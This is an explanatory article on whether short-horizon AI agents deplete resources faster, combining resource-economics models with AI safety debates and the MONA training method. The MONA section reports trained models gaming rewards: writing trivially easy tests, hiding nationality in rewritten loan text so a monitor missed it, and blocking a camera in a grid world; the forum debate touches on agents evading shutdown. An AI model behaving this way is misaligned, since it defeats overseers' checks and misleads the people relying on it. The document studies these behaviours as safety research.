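# Whether short-horizon AI agents consume resources more intensively within their window

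## The claim that impatience concentrates resource use

An AI agent's horizon is how much of the future affects its choices, which could be an hour or several decades. This matters for safety because almost any distant goal gives an agent a reason to gather money, computing power and influence first. Some writers on AI safety therefore recommend short horizons, since an agent whose objective ends tonight gains nothing from a ten-year plan to accumulate resources. Critics answer that such an agent also has no reason to leave anything for tomorrow, and will use up whatever it can reach today. Economists have studied a version of this problem in mines, forests and fisheries, where the owner's impatience affects how fast the stock runs down.

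### A one-day agent

A contributor to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI risk, illustrated the proposal with a far stronger successor to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its objective would be to maximise the expected money in one bank account for a day and then maximise the probability of shutting itself off. Clocks on satellites or deep-space probes would determine when the day ended. The contributor conceded that such an agent might cause a lot of damage, but expected the damage to stay within a limited radius because improving its own capabilities or evading shutdown would bring little return within a single day, and hidden copies would have no reward to pursue afterwards.

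Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an unlimited horizon is best if the agent has the right goals. He argued that things keep getting worse as the horizon shortens, because the agent willingly destroys resources for short-term prosperity. At some point the trend reverses, and the agent becomes too short-sighted to do much damage and is fairly easy to control. Demski thought that this point depends hugely on the agent's capabilities. A powerful enough system might do great harm within hours, and he thought that even a horizon of seconds would be risky.

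Demski offered this picture without a model or data, though the economics of resources that an agent must first reach allows a formal test of it. His curve also assumes an agent with the right goals. If the goals are bad, a long horizon is no longer better, and the one-day proposal guards against patient agents with bad goals.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the contributor's argument is about how much of the world the agent brings under its control, while Demski's is about what happens to the part it already controls. A comment under *against discount rates*, another forum post, connects the two by saying that agents who care little about the future can do it great damage "if so empowered". Without that power, the worry mostly goes away. But some who favour short horizons would keep the agents powerful. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Barak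 and Edelman, suggests more emphasis on systems that are as powerful as long-horizon ones and differ only in being restricted to short horizons. On Demski's curve, such systems are safe only if the horizon is very short.

### Terms

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, usually represents impatience with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it arrives one step late, 81 after two steps and about 35 after ten. A lower γ makes the agent more impatient.

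Economists tend to state the same impatience as a *discount rate*, δ, a percentage per step, with γ = 1/(1+δ). A discount rate of 25% gives a discount factor of 0.8. A higher rate means a lower factor, so confusing the two can reverse a claim's meaning. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post on short-sighted agents, uses "discount at 0" to describe the most impatient agent possible, whose discount factor is 0, whereas an agent with a discount *rate* of 0 is perfectly patient.

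The *effective horizon* is roughly how many steps ahead a discounting agent gives weight to, usually taken as 1/(1−γ). That makes 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This is a rule of thumb, since an agent with γ = 0.9 still places about 35% of its total weight on rewards more than ten steps out. The *window* is a broader term for the stretch of time whose results count for the agent, whether it ends at a set time or fades out. The one-day agent has a window of 24 hours, while an agent with γ = 0.9 per day has a window of about ten days, with no sharp cutoff.

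The *stock* of a resource is the amount available at a given moment. A lake with 1,000 fish has a stock of 1,000, which falls to 700 after a catch of 300. *Extent* is the share of the world's resources within the agent's reach. If the world has ten such lakes and the agent has access to one, its extent is 10%. *Intensity* is the share of the stock within reach that the agent uses up per step. If a step is one season and the agent catches 300 of the 1,000 fish in its lake that season, its intensity is 30%.

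The catch depends on both extent and intensity, so an agent can fish more intensively and still catch less. Suppose a second agent has access to all ten lakes and takes 5% of the fish in each. It catches 500 fish in the season, while the agent with one lake catches 300 despite fishing six times as intensively.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes "time horizons" that measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not its patience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the figure as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, cites a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The figure is not the time the model spends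 working, since AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does it show whether the model would give up a reward now for a larger one later. A system could have a METR horizon of many hours and a window of one step, and Demski's argument is about systems with that mixture of high capability and low patience.

### Three ways to shorten a horizon

People use "short-horizon" to describe different kinds of agents, which behave differently. For example, an agent might draw on a stock of 100 units that grows by 10% a step, with a reward equal to the amount it takes.

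Steep discounting shrinks later rewards but never reduces them to zero. An agent with γ = 0.5 takes all 100 units at once, because waiting a step would bring 110 units that count as only 55. But a reward ten steps away keeps 1/1,024 of its value, so a prize of more than 1,024 units at that distance outweighs one unit today. Steep discounting therefore leaves a real gap in protection when an agent could come to control something very large.

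A hard cut-off date has the opposite effect. Rewards before the date count in full, and rewards after it count for nothing, however large. With a five-step window and no discounting, the agent leaves the growing stock alone until the last step and then takes all of it, about 146 units by then.

The one-day proposal is not a pure case of a cut-off. Another participant in the thread objected that the agent merely changes objectives after a day, and that ending the world would be a very reliable way of making sure nobody ever turned it back on. The contributor answered that the objective gives no credit for *staying* off, only for shutting down, and that more money would be the easier gain. The objection still has some force as a warning about drafting, because an end date binds only if every term in the objective stops there. (The person who deploys a one-day agent may also deploy another the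 next day, and whether the copies would then act as one long-lived agent is a dispute about successive agents on one resource.)

The remaining way is to reward each step alone. LessWrong's reference page *Myopia* describes this as the extreme form of short-sightedness, in which the agent considers only immediate rewards. Faced with the growing stock, this agent takes 100 units at once, as the steep discounter does, but unlike the discounter it would do so no matter how large the later reward was.

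### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned step-by-step reward into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent picks the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards, each reduced by γ for every step of delay. A myopic agent drops the sum. This amounts, as they point out, to γ = 0 or an effective horizon of one step. Since such an agent has no reason to prepare for anything, they add a second reward, and the agent maximises

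r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. David Lindner, one of the authors, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the aim is to have AI systems pursue only strategies that humans can understand and oversee.

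For resource use, the approval term matters most because it can serve as a *leftover value*, which is credit in the agent's objective for any stock left when its window ends. Suppose the overseer grants approval worth 120 units for leaving the growing stock alone. The one-step agent then leaves it alone because taking it would bring only 100, so the restraint depends entirely on the overseer's patience.

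Farquhar and colleagues did not test this claim. Their experiments concern reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in ways its designers did not want. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back. In another, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in the wording so that a monitor missed it. With MONA, it did not.

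The closest thing to a resource problem is a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns a reward, and a camera ends the episode as soon as it detects one there. Agents with a longer optimization horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both. Fully myopic agents did not, because blocking the camera earns nothing on the step when it happens. This is decent evidence, in a toy setting, for the contributor's half of the argument, since the longer horizon led agents to collect more. It does not test Demski's half, because the grid has no stock that an agent could save for later or use up too fast.

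Two of MONA's limits carry over to resources. When the researchers derived the approval from outcomes, by letting a frozen model finish the loan task and scoring the result, the hacking returned. An overseer who wants the agent to spare a stock therefore has to forecast the value of what is left, and will sometimes get it wrong. MONA also doesn't prevent harm that fits within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than an agent would need to do something unacceptable, but they acknowledge that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, though how severe is uncertain. Demski's remark about seconds concerns the same difficulty.

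They also describe an intermediate design, M-step myopia, in which the agent at every step counts the rewards of the next M steps, plus approval at the end, and ignores everything later. This resembles a cut-off date, except that the window moves forward with the agent and never closes. Without the approval term, an agent with a rolling five-step window on the growing stock would always plan to take everything on the window's last step, so it would never take anything as long as the stock kept growing.

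All of this describes the objective that designers specify, but a trained model may have a different horizon. Farquhar and colleagues note that myopically trained agents can still act on longer plans, much as language models trained only to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs.

### What "more intensively" can mean

Intensity per step has an exact definition, but people who say that impatient agents use resources "more intensively" often mean something looser, such as a higher rate at the start, a larger share of the reachable stock taken, earlier exhaustion, or a larger total. For example, a lake might hold at most 1,000 fish, with the fish left after each year's catch increasing by 10%. One agent takes 500 a year for as long as it can, and another takes 90.

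| Measure | Takes 500 a year | Takes 90 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock caught in year 1 | 50% | 9% |
| Fish left after three years | 0 | 1,000 |
| Year of exhaustion | 3 | never |
| Total catch after 3 years | 1,055 | 270 |
| Total catch after 20 years | 1,055 | 1,800 |

The impatient agent, the heavy fisher, leads on every measure for the first eleven years. In year 12 the other agent's total overtakes its total, and the gap grows from then on. Whether the impatient agent uses more therefore depends on the length of the period measured.

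The other measures don't always move together either. If a store of 100 units does not regrow, an agent that takes 50, 30 and 20 units and an agent that takes 20 a year for five years both take the whole store, so their totals and shares are the same. They differ only in the starting rate and the date of exhaustion. The agent with the five-step cut-off takes nothing at first, while its stock grows, but eventually takes all of it. If agents can also differ in extent, one that uses ten lakes at low intensity can take more in total than one that uses a single lake at high intensity.

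The theory, the experiments and the field observations give different answers for these four measures. A short-horizon agent can use a stock faster at first than a long-horizon agent would, without using more of it in total.

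## Theory of one agent using a stock it already holds

The faster start is easiest to see when the agent already controls the stock and nobody else can draw on it. Every agent then has the same extent, so patient and impatient agents can differ only in intensity. How fast the stock runs down depends on the agent's patience and on how much it values each extra unit, though in some cases patience makes no difference.

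### A fixed stock with logarithmic utility

Suppose an agent holds 100 units of something that never regrows, and uses an amount c at each step. Its *utility*, a number for how much it values that amount, is the natural logarithm of c. With this utility each doubling adds the same value, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. Using nothing at all would be infinitely bad, so the agent always saves something for later. It maximises

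ln c<sub>0</sub> + γ ln c<sub>1</sub> + γ² ln c<sub>2</sub> + …

where the amounts cannot add up to more than the stock.

When the agent is using c units, a small increase adds 1/c to its utility per extra unit. Moving a small amount from this step to the next loses 1/c<sub>0</sub> of utility per unit moved and gains γ/c<sub>1</sub>. Under the best plan no such move helps, so the loss equals the gain and c<sub>1</sub> = γc<sub>0</sub>. The same holds for every later pair of steps, so each amount is γ times the one before. The amounts sum to c<sub>0</sub>(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c<sub>0</sub>/(1−γ), which must equal the stock S, so c<sub>0</sub> = (1−γ)S. The agent then faces the same problem with γS units, so at every step it uses the share 1−γ of what remains.

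The intensity is therefore one divided by the effective horizon. An agent that looks about ten steps ahead uses a tenth of its remaining stock at each step. After n steps the share γ<sup>n</sup> remains, so the agent has used 90% of the stock after ln(0.1)/ln(γ) steps.

| Discount factor γ | Share used per step | Steps until 90% is gone | Left of 100 units after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 229 | 90.4 |
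| 0.9 | 10% | 22 | 34.9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.3 | 0.1 |

On speed, this supports Demski's half of the argument, though all three agents use up the whole stock in the long run.

The calculation also works for agents that don't discount at a constant rate. With logarithmic utility, the amount an agent plans to use at a step is proportional to the weight it gives that step. The share of the remaining stock it uses now is therefore the weight on the present step divided by the total weight on the present and all later steps.

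How intensively an agent uses its stock depends on how quickly extra units lose value to it, as well as on its patience. Economists often use a family of utilities in which an extra unit is worth 1/c<sup>σ</sup> to an agent consuming c, so a higher σ means that value falls faster as consumption rises. Logarithmic utility is the case σ = 1. The agent uses a share 1−γ<sup>1/σ</sup> of its remaining stock per step. *The Optimal Extraction of Non-Renewable Resources Under Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dugan and Trimborn, 2020) gives the continuous-time version, in which the share is the discount rate divided by σ. With γ = 0.9, an agent with σ = 2 uses about 5% per step, while an agent with σ = 0.1 uses 65%, which is more than the 50% used by an agent with γ = 0.5 and logarithmic utility. Fast use alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is impatient or still values extra units highly when it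 is already consuming a lot.

### Hotelling's mine owner

Hotelling (1931) studied the same trade-off for a mine owner who can sell ore now and bank the proceeds at interest rate r. If the price of ore will rise more slowly than r, the owner should sell everything now. If it will rise faster, the owner should wait. Owners are willing to sell some now and some later only if the price rises at exactly r, which is Hotelling's rule. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1975), in *The Optimal Consumption of Depletable Natural Resources*, derived the rule for competing sellers who have no extraction costs and can foresee demand. They also proved that the resulting pace of extraction is best for society if the market interest rate equals the rate at which society discounts the future.

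Suppose there are 100 tonnes of ore to sell over two years, and each year's price is 100 dollars minus one dollar for every tonne sold that year. At an interest rate of 10%, the price has to rise from about 47.6 to 52.4 dollars, so about 52 tonnes are sold in the first year and 48 in the second. At a rate of 100%, the split is about 67 and 33. A higher rate shifts sales earlier, as a lower γ shifts consumption earlier for the agent with logarithmic utility. Each extra tonne sold in the first year lowers that year's price, which prevents a rush to sell.

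Hotelling's rule uses the market interest rate r, whatever the owner's own discount rate. An impatient owner who can borrow at r does best to mine at the same pace as a patient owner and borrow against the later sales. So impatience speeds up extraction only where the agent can't trade its future income for money now. Most artificial agents in training environments are in that position, because their only way to get reward earlier is to use the stock earlier.

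Hotelling also remarked that, whatever the rate of production, some people will point to the eventual exhaustion and call for more delay. His remark fits the calculation for logarithmic utility, in which even a very patient agent runs its stock down towards zero. Exhaustion of a fixed stock is therefore poor evidence that its user was short-sighted.

### Linear rewards and hard cut-offs

Many artificial agents get a reward in proportion to what they collect, such as points in a game or money in an account. This is linear utility, σ = 0 in the family above. A unit used now is worth 1 and a unit used next step is worth γ, so an agent with a fixed stock and no limit on how much it can use at once takes everything on the first step. This holds for any γ below 1, whether 0.1 or 0.99, so lengthening the agent's horizon from two steps to a hundred would change nothing. If γ = 1, the agent is indifferent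 about when it uses the stock.

The horizon matters again if there is a limit on how fast the agent can use the stock, because a short window can then reduce total use. If the agent can take at most 10 units per step, every agent that discounts takes 10 per step until the 100 units run out or its window closes. An agent whose window closes after four steps takes 40 and has no use for the other 60. The LessWrong contributor makes the same argument about the one-day agent.

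Without such a limit, an agent facing a hard cut-off uses its whole stock. With logarithmic utility and no discounting, an agent with 100 units and ten steps uses 10 units in each step. Its intensity, the share of the remaining stock it uses, rises from 10% on the first step to 50% on the ninth and 100% on the tenth. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it uses about 15 units on the first step and 6 on the last, and still exhausts the stock.

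The cut-off makes the most difference to patient agents. After ten steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 and no cut-off has about 90 units left. With a ten-step cut-off it has none, and it uses about 10.5% of the stock in the first step rather than 1%. Halving the window from ten steps to five roughly doubles that first-step use. For an agent with γ = 0.5 the ten-step cut-off hardly matters, because it would have used 99.9 of the 100 units by then anyway. The critics of short horizons are therefore right that a shorter window means more intensive use when an agent already holds the stock and can use it at any rate.

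### Stocks that regrow

If the stock regrows, an agent can gain by leaving a unit alone. With 5% growth per step, that unit becomes 1.05 units at the next step, which are worth 1.05γ now. An agent with linear utility therefore gains by waiting only if 1.05γ is greater than 1. This means γ must exceed 1/1.05, or about 0.952, which is equivalent to a discount rate below 5%.

In 1973, the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark concluded that if a species grows more slowly than its owner discounts the future, the owner can make more money by killing all the animals and investing the proceeds. One of his examples was the blue whale, which reproduces slowly. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, restated the condition as a comparison between the discount rate and the species' maximum growth rate, for the case where profit is proportional to the harvest.

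If the stock grows by 5% per step, an agent with γ = 0.95 takes everything, because a unit left in the stock is worth only 0.9975 units now. At γ = 0.96 that unit is worth 1.008 units, and the agent leaves it. The agent conserves the stock only if its effective horizon is longer than (1+g)/g steps, where g is the growth per step. This threshold is 21 steps for 5% growth and 3 steps for 50% growth, so the same agent may conserve fast-growing bacteria and wipe out slow-growing whales. The length of a step also matters. An agent that acts once a minute with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 minutes, and would spare only stocks that grow by more than about 1% a minute. To spare a forest that grows by 5% a year, it would need an effective horizon of about 20 years.

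With logarithmic utility the threshold is the same, but the stock changes gradually. The agent again uses a share 1−γ of the stock at each step, so the stock changes by a factor of γ(1+g) per step. With γ = 0.9 and 5% growth, the stock shrinks by 5.5% per step and is 90% gone after about 41 steps, compared with 22 for a stock that doesn't regrow.

A real population's growth rate falls as it approaches the most its habitat can support. Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, describes a common model of this, in which a stock of x grows by rx(1−x/K) per year. Here K is the largest possible stock and r is the growth rate when the stock is very small. Suppose K is 1,000 fish, r is 20%, and catching fish costs nothing. A sole owner keeps fishing until leaving one more fish in the water would increase next year's growth by exactly the discount rate.

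| Owner's discount rate | Fish left after each harvest | Yearly catch after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 500 | 50 |
| 5% | 375 | 47 |
| 10% | 250 | 37.5 |
| 20% or more | 0 | 0 |

Below the extinction threshold, an impatient owner therefore depletes part of the stock but not all of it. Starting from a full lake, the owner with a 5% rate catches 625 fish in the first season, while the very patient owner catches 500. The very patient owner then catches about three more fish a year than the other and takes forty years to match the other's total catch.

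The discount rate can also matter much less than this comparison suggests. Many species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. Cropper proved that if the stock starts close enough to this minimum, extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate, as long as harvesting some of the animals below the minimum is profitable. The stock grows so slowly near the minimum that the owner would have to wait too long for a worthwhile harvest.

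Suppose the minimum is 100 fish, the number above the minimum grows by 20% a season, and the lake holds at most 1,000. An agent with γ = 0.9 and linear utility would conserve a full lake, because a permanent catch of 150 a season is worth 1,500 fish now. But if only 101 fish are left, the agent would have to wait 37 seasons for its first catch. Everything it could catch by waiting is worth about 29 fish now, so it takes the 101. The break-even point is about 110 fish. An agent with γ = 0.99 would wait even at 101, because it values the future catch at more than 10,000 fish now. Cropper's result holds for every positive discount rate, but the range of stocks in which a very patient owner chooses extinction can be extremely narrow.

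Cropper also found that an owner whose discount rate exceeds the species' growth rate may still conserve the species if the stock starts out large and each extra unit of harvest is worth less than the one before. Whether the owner conserves it therefore depends partly on how much of the stock earlier users left.

### Harvest costs

The analysis so far assumes that harvesting costs nothing, but fish are harder to find when there are fewer of them. Clark's essay describes a 1954 model by the economist H. S. Gordon in which the catch is proportional to both the fishing effort and the number of fish. If a unit of effort costs c, a fish sells for p, and each unit of effort catches a fraction q of the stock, fishing is profitable only while the stock exceeds c/(pq).

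For example, a day's fishing might catch 1% of the fish in a lake and cost 30 dollars, with fish selling for 10 dollars each. With 1,000 fish in the lake, the day's catch brings in 100 dollars, for a profit of 70. At 300 fish, the catch brings in only 30 dollars and there is no profit. Gordon's model concerns fisheries that nobody owns, but a sole owner with γ = 0 stops at the same point, because such an owner values only today's profit. The most impatient agent possible therefore takes 700 of the 1,000 fish and leaves 300.

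Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, argued that extinction depends only on how the minimum viable population compares with the smallest population that is profitable to exploit. If the lake needs 100 fish to sustain its population, the remaining 300 can recover. If better equipment cuts the cost of a day's fishing to 3 dollars, the agent stops at 30 fish, and the population dies out. Under Clark's formula, anything that lowers the cost of harvesting or raises the price of the product leads to a smaller stock. Relying on costs to restrain an impatient agent is therefore risky if the agent is good at lowering them, as a capable AI system might be.

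Even a harvesting cost that rises without limit as the stock approaches zero doesn't guarantee that the species survives. Cropper pointed out that it can still be profitable to push the population below its viable minimum, after which it dies out without further harvesting. The cost protects the species only if it is high enough to stop the harvest above that minimum.

Extraction costs can also protect minerals and other fixed stocks. Weinstein and Zeckhauser extended Hotelling's rule to the case of a constant cost per unit, where price minus cost rises at the interest rate. If extraction costs too much compared with what buyers will pay, part of the stock stays in the ground for good. They thought this might happen with sand and gravel, and possibly with coal, but probably not with oil.

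### Impatience that falls with delay

Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate falls as the delay grows, so the agent discounts next year heavily but hardly distinguishes year 200 from year 201. Dugan and Trimborn found that this slows extraction in a model with a fixed stock, even though the high near-term discount rate might be expected to speed it up.

To compare hyperbolic discounting with a constant rate, they chose the parameters so that a constant stream of utility had the same present value under both. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Dugan (2018) used a constant rate of 1.75% a year and a hyperbolic rate that started at about 4% and fell towards zero. With logarithmic utility, both planners begin by extracting 1.75% of the stock a year. The hyperbolic planner then cuts back faster, extracting less each year than the constant-rate planner for about 150 years and more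 after that. By the formulas in the thesis, it has 40% of the stock left after a century, while the constant-rate planner has 17%.

Both planners start by using the same share of the stock because the researchers gave them the same total weight. An agent with logarithmic utility uses a share equal to the present's fraction of that total. The hyperbolic planner puts more of the weight on the distant future, so it saves more for that period.

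The result depends on the normalisation. Compared with a planner who discounts at a constant 1%, the same hyperbolic planner extracts faster at first and has 56% of the stock left after fifty years, while the constant-rate planner has 61%. The finding is therefore that hyperbolic discounting slows extraction when the overall level of impatience is held equal, not that it does so in general. Dugan and Trimborn also restrict the result to σ ≥ 1, the range they consider realistic for people. When they added machinery and other capital to the model and fitted it to US data, the hyperbolic economy extracted faster for about the first 25 years and more slowly afterwards.

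The saving also depends on the planner sticking to its plan. Dugan and Trimborn use hyperbolic discounting tied to the calendar, so when the planner reconsiders in year 50, it still prefers the plan it made in year 0. An agent that restarted its discounting every year would again apply a high discount rate to the coming year. With logarithmic utility, it would extract 1.75% every year, the same as the constant-rate planner, and the saving would disappear. An AI agent that replans at each step with the same discount weights is closer to this second kind.

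### Agents that are about to run out

Running low on a resource can also change which risks an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a budget and a set number of steps. Rewards add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its total reward and has no built-in risk preference.

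An agent can't lose more than its budget, so it ignores the part of any loss beyond that, as the owner of a bankrupt company doesn't pay all its debts. This makes gambling attractive. But an agent that runs out of budget also loses every later reward, which makes caution attractive, and it has more to lose when more steps remain.

The researchers proved that the balance depends on both the horizon and the budget. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. With a small budget and many steps left, it prefers actions that keep it going, even if their expected reward is lower. With a small budget close to the end, it picks the action with the best upside and ignores the size of the downside.

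The paper's example is an AI assistant whose user will leave once their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. Asking for more detail reliably gains 1 point. A moderate answer gains 10 points with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, averaging 7. An extreme answer gains 10 points with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, averaging 4.5. If one round remains and satisfaction is 10, the assistant can lose only 10 points. The moderate answer then averages 8 and the extreme answer 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer.

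Larger penalties don't fix this, because an assistant that can lose only 10 is unaffected when the loss rises from 100 to 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that designers have to make a safe alternative more rewarding, and that this works reliably only if some action can't lead to the bad outcome. In the example, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 points. Lengthening the horizon also helps. In one of their calculations, the agent gave up the risky action when the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

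This result is about gambling with a stock, and unlike in the models above, ordinary use doesn't shrink the agent's budget. It is still relevant to short horizons, because an agent that draws down its own budget before a hard cut-off may end up with few steps and little left to lose. The model assumes a single resource and an agent that plans perfectly and knows the exact outcome probabilities, so it is unclear how far the result applies to real systems.

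### Credit for what remains

The main reply to the worry that short-horizon agents overuse resources is to reward the agent for what it leaves behind, which MONA's approval reward can do. In the simplest case, there are two steps and 100 units that don't regrow. The agent acts only on the first step, and somebody else uses the remainder on the second. The designer gives the second step 0.9 times as much weight as the first. An agent with logarithmic utility that gives the second step no weight takes all 100 units.

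Now the designer adds a credit of 0.9 times the logarithm of whatever remains. The agent maximises

ln c + 0.9 ln(100 − c)

and the best choice has 1/c = 0.9/(100 − c), so c is 100/1.9, or about 52.6 units. It leaves 47.4, which is exactly what an agent with γ = 0.9 would do if its window covered both steps. If use will go on indefinitely after the first step, the correct credit is 9 times the logarithm of the remainder, and the agent takes 10 units, the same 10% as a patient agent with γ = 0.9. A one-step agent can therefore conserve as well as a patient one, provided that the credit is right.

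An overseer can get the same result by charging for use. If the agent loses 0.019 points of utility for each unit it takes, it stops when an extra unit would be worth less than that, which again happens at 52.6 units. But the overseer has to know the size of the stock to set the charge. If the overseer believes there are 200 units, the charge is half the correct level, and the agent empties the stock. If the overseer believes there are 50, the agent takes only about 26. The credit avoids this error because the agent can see the stock and works out the split itself. With either method, the overseer still has to know how quickly the stock regrows, how valuable it will be later and how its later users will treat it.

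Mistakes about the regrowth rate or the weight on the second step matter most when utility is linear. If the stock regrows by 10% and the overseer weights the second step at 0.9, each unit left is worth 0.99 of a unit used in the first step, so the agent should take everything in the first step. If the overseer thinks the stock regrows by 12%, each unit left is valued at 1.008, and the agent will take nothing in the first step. With logarithmic utility, small errors have small effects. For example, a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the agent's first-step use from 52.6 to 55.6 units.

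Weinstein and Zeckhauser point out that their market result also applies to publicly owned resources if a central authority charges the right amount for each unit removed. In Hotelling's case, that charge rises at the interest rate. But they note that in many cases the authority charges too little or nothing, and people overuse the resource. Governments have had the same information problem that an AI system's overseer would have, and they have also had political reasons to keep charges low.

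The work on survival pressure suggests another limit on charges. An agent that stops when its budget reaches zero will ignore any charge larger than the budget, so a charge loses its effect when the agent is close to running out of budget. A credit for the remaining stock avoids this problem if the agent still receives it after it has to stop.

However, an agent that earns credit for every unit it holds at the end has a reason to take control of more units before then, including ones it would otherwise have left alone. A charge on use doesn't create this incentive. Designers who prefer credits could remove the incentive by giving credit only for the stock the agent started with.

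## Theory of resources that must first be reached

An agent rarely starts with everything it could use. Extracting ore requires a mine, harvesting timber requires a road, and an AI agent that needs more computing power has to rent it or break into someone else's machines. These steps take effort or resources now and bring benefits later, and an impatient agent gives those benefits less weight. The impatience that makes an agent use up its holdings quickly can therefore also stop it from acquiring more.

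### Mines that need equipment

The mine owners in the example of Hotelling's rule had 100 tonnes of ore to sell over two years and could mine it for free. Suppose each tonne of yearly output requires 50 dollars of equipment that keeps its value. The equipment costs the owner the interest on 50 dollars, or 5 dollars a tonne at a rate of 10% and 50 dollars a tonne at 100%. Owners will sell in both years only if the price minus this cost rises at the interest rate.

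| Interest rate | Tonnes sold in year 1, free mining | Tonnes sold in year 1, with equipment | Total sold, with equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 52 | 100 |
| 50% | 60 | 55 | 100 |
| 100% | 67 | 50 | 100 |
| 120% | 69 | 40 | 80 |

With equipment, first-year sales rise until the rate reaches about 45% and then fall. Above 100%, some of the ore is never mined.

Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, argued that economists were wrong to assume that a higher discount rate always speeds depletion. The effect depends on the capital needed to extract the resource, the capital needed to produce a substitute, and the size of the stock. Farzin showed that there are always at least two ranges of stock size in which a higher rate slows depletion.

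The reason this can happen is clearest when the resource is either very plentiful or nearly gone. A plentiful resource sells for little more than it costs to extract, and that cost includes interest. If the owners above had 200 tonnes, they would sell 95 tonnes in the first year at a rate of 10%, 75 at 50% and 50 at 100%. A resource that is nearly gone sells for close to the price of its substitute. If the substitute costs 20 dollars a tonne to make plus the interest on 50 dollars of plant, its price is 25 dollars at a rate of 10% and 45 dollars at 50%. Buyers then use 75 tonnes a year at the lower rate and 55 at the higher one, so the remaining ore lasts longer at the higher rate.

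Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, estimated the size of these effects by simulating the copper and bituminous coal industries. A higher rate makes ore in the ground worth less to its owner, which speeds up extraction, but it also makes the capital for extraction more expensive. At the discount rates Stollery estimated for the two minerals, the effects roughly cancelled, so the rate of extraction hardly depended on the discount rate. Similarly, first-year sales in the example above stay at about 55 tonnes between rates of 30% and 60%. Stollery concluded that mining firms don't necessarily conserve too little just because their discount rates exceed society's. The finding comes from simulations of two capital-intensive industries and shouldn't be expected to hold where extraction needs little equipment.

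Only part of this carries over to an impatient AI agent. Farzin's discount rate is also the cost of capital for the whole economy, so it changes the price of substitutes, which one agent's impatience would not do. But an agent that gives up immediate reward to get its equipment does need a larger later return to justify that investment when its γ is lower. This restraint disappears if the agent receives the tools, accounts and permissions it needs at the start, because it then has no investment to make and is in the same position as an agent that already holds the stock.

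### Logging as an investment

Bulte and van Soest (1996), in *A Note on High Discount Rates and Depletion of Primary Forests*, found a similar reversal for timber, though their model has no capital costs. A government gives a firm the right to log a tropical forest for a fixed period, and the firm has to clear all of it by the end. The forest starts as *primary* forest, which nobody has logged and which has no net growth. The firm first removes the largest trees from each hectare, which gives the smaller trees light and space to grow. It cuts this *secondary* forest later.

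Logging a hectare of primary forest therefore brings in money now and starts a second crop. A higher discount rate makes the firm want the money sooner, but it also makes the second crop worth less today. Young trees that will be worth 100 dollars in 20 years are worth about 67 dollars today at a rate of 2% and 15 dollars at 10%.

Bulte and van Soest solved the model numerically for 550 hectares, a 50-year concession and secondary forest that grows by 5% a year. As the discount rate rose, making the firm less patient, the time it took to log all the primary forest first lengthened and then shortened. Each increase in the rate also led the firm to start cutting secondary forest later.

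The researchers picked their parameter values arbitrarily, though they report that the pattern held for others. The pattern also depends on the government enforcing the contract's end date, which they say governments in tropical countries often struggle to do. In their model, the firm's impatience can come from fear of losing the forest. If the firm expects a 10% chance each year that a hostile government will take the concession away, its discount rate rises by about 10.5 percentage points.

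They also cite Price (1991), who argues that lower discount rates can be bad for forests because cheaper capital makes more logging projects worth starting. The same consideration applies to the mine, but here it affects how much forest is opened to logging, since a whole forest stays out of reach if nobody starts a project there.

### Holdings that grow

Equipment can also be used to get more equipment. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit and invests whatever it doesn't use, which then grows by 10% per step. With logarithmic utility, the agent uses the share 1−γ of its holdings at each step, however fast they grow.

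| Discount factor γ | Used on the first step | Total used in 100 steps | Holdings after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 90 | 82 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 567 | about 5,000 |

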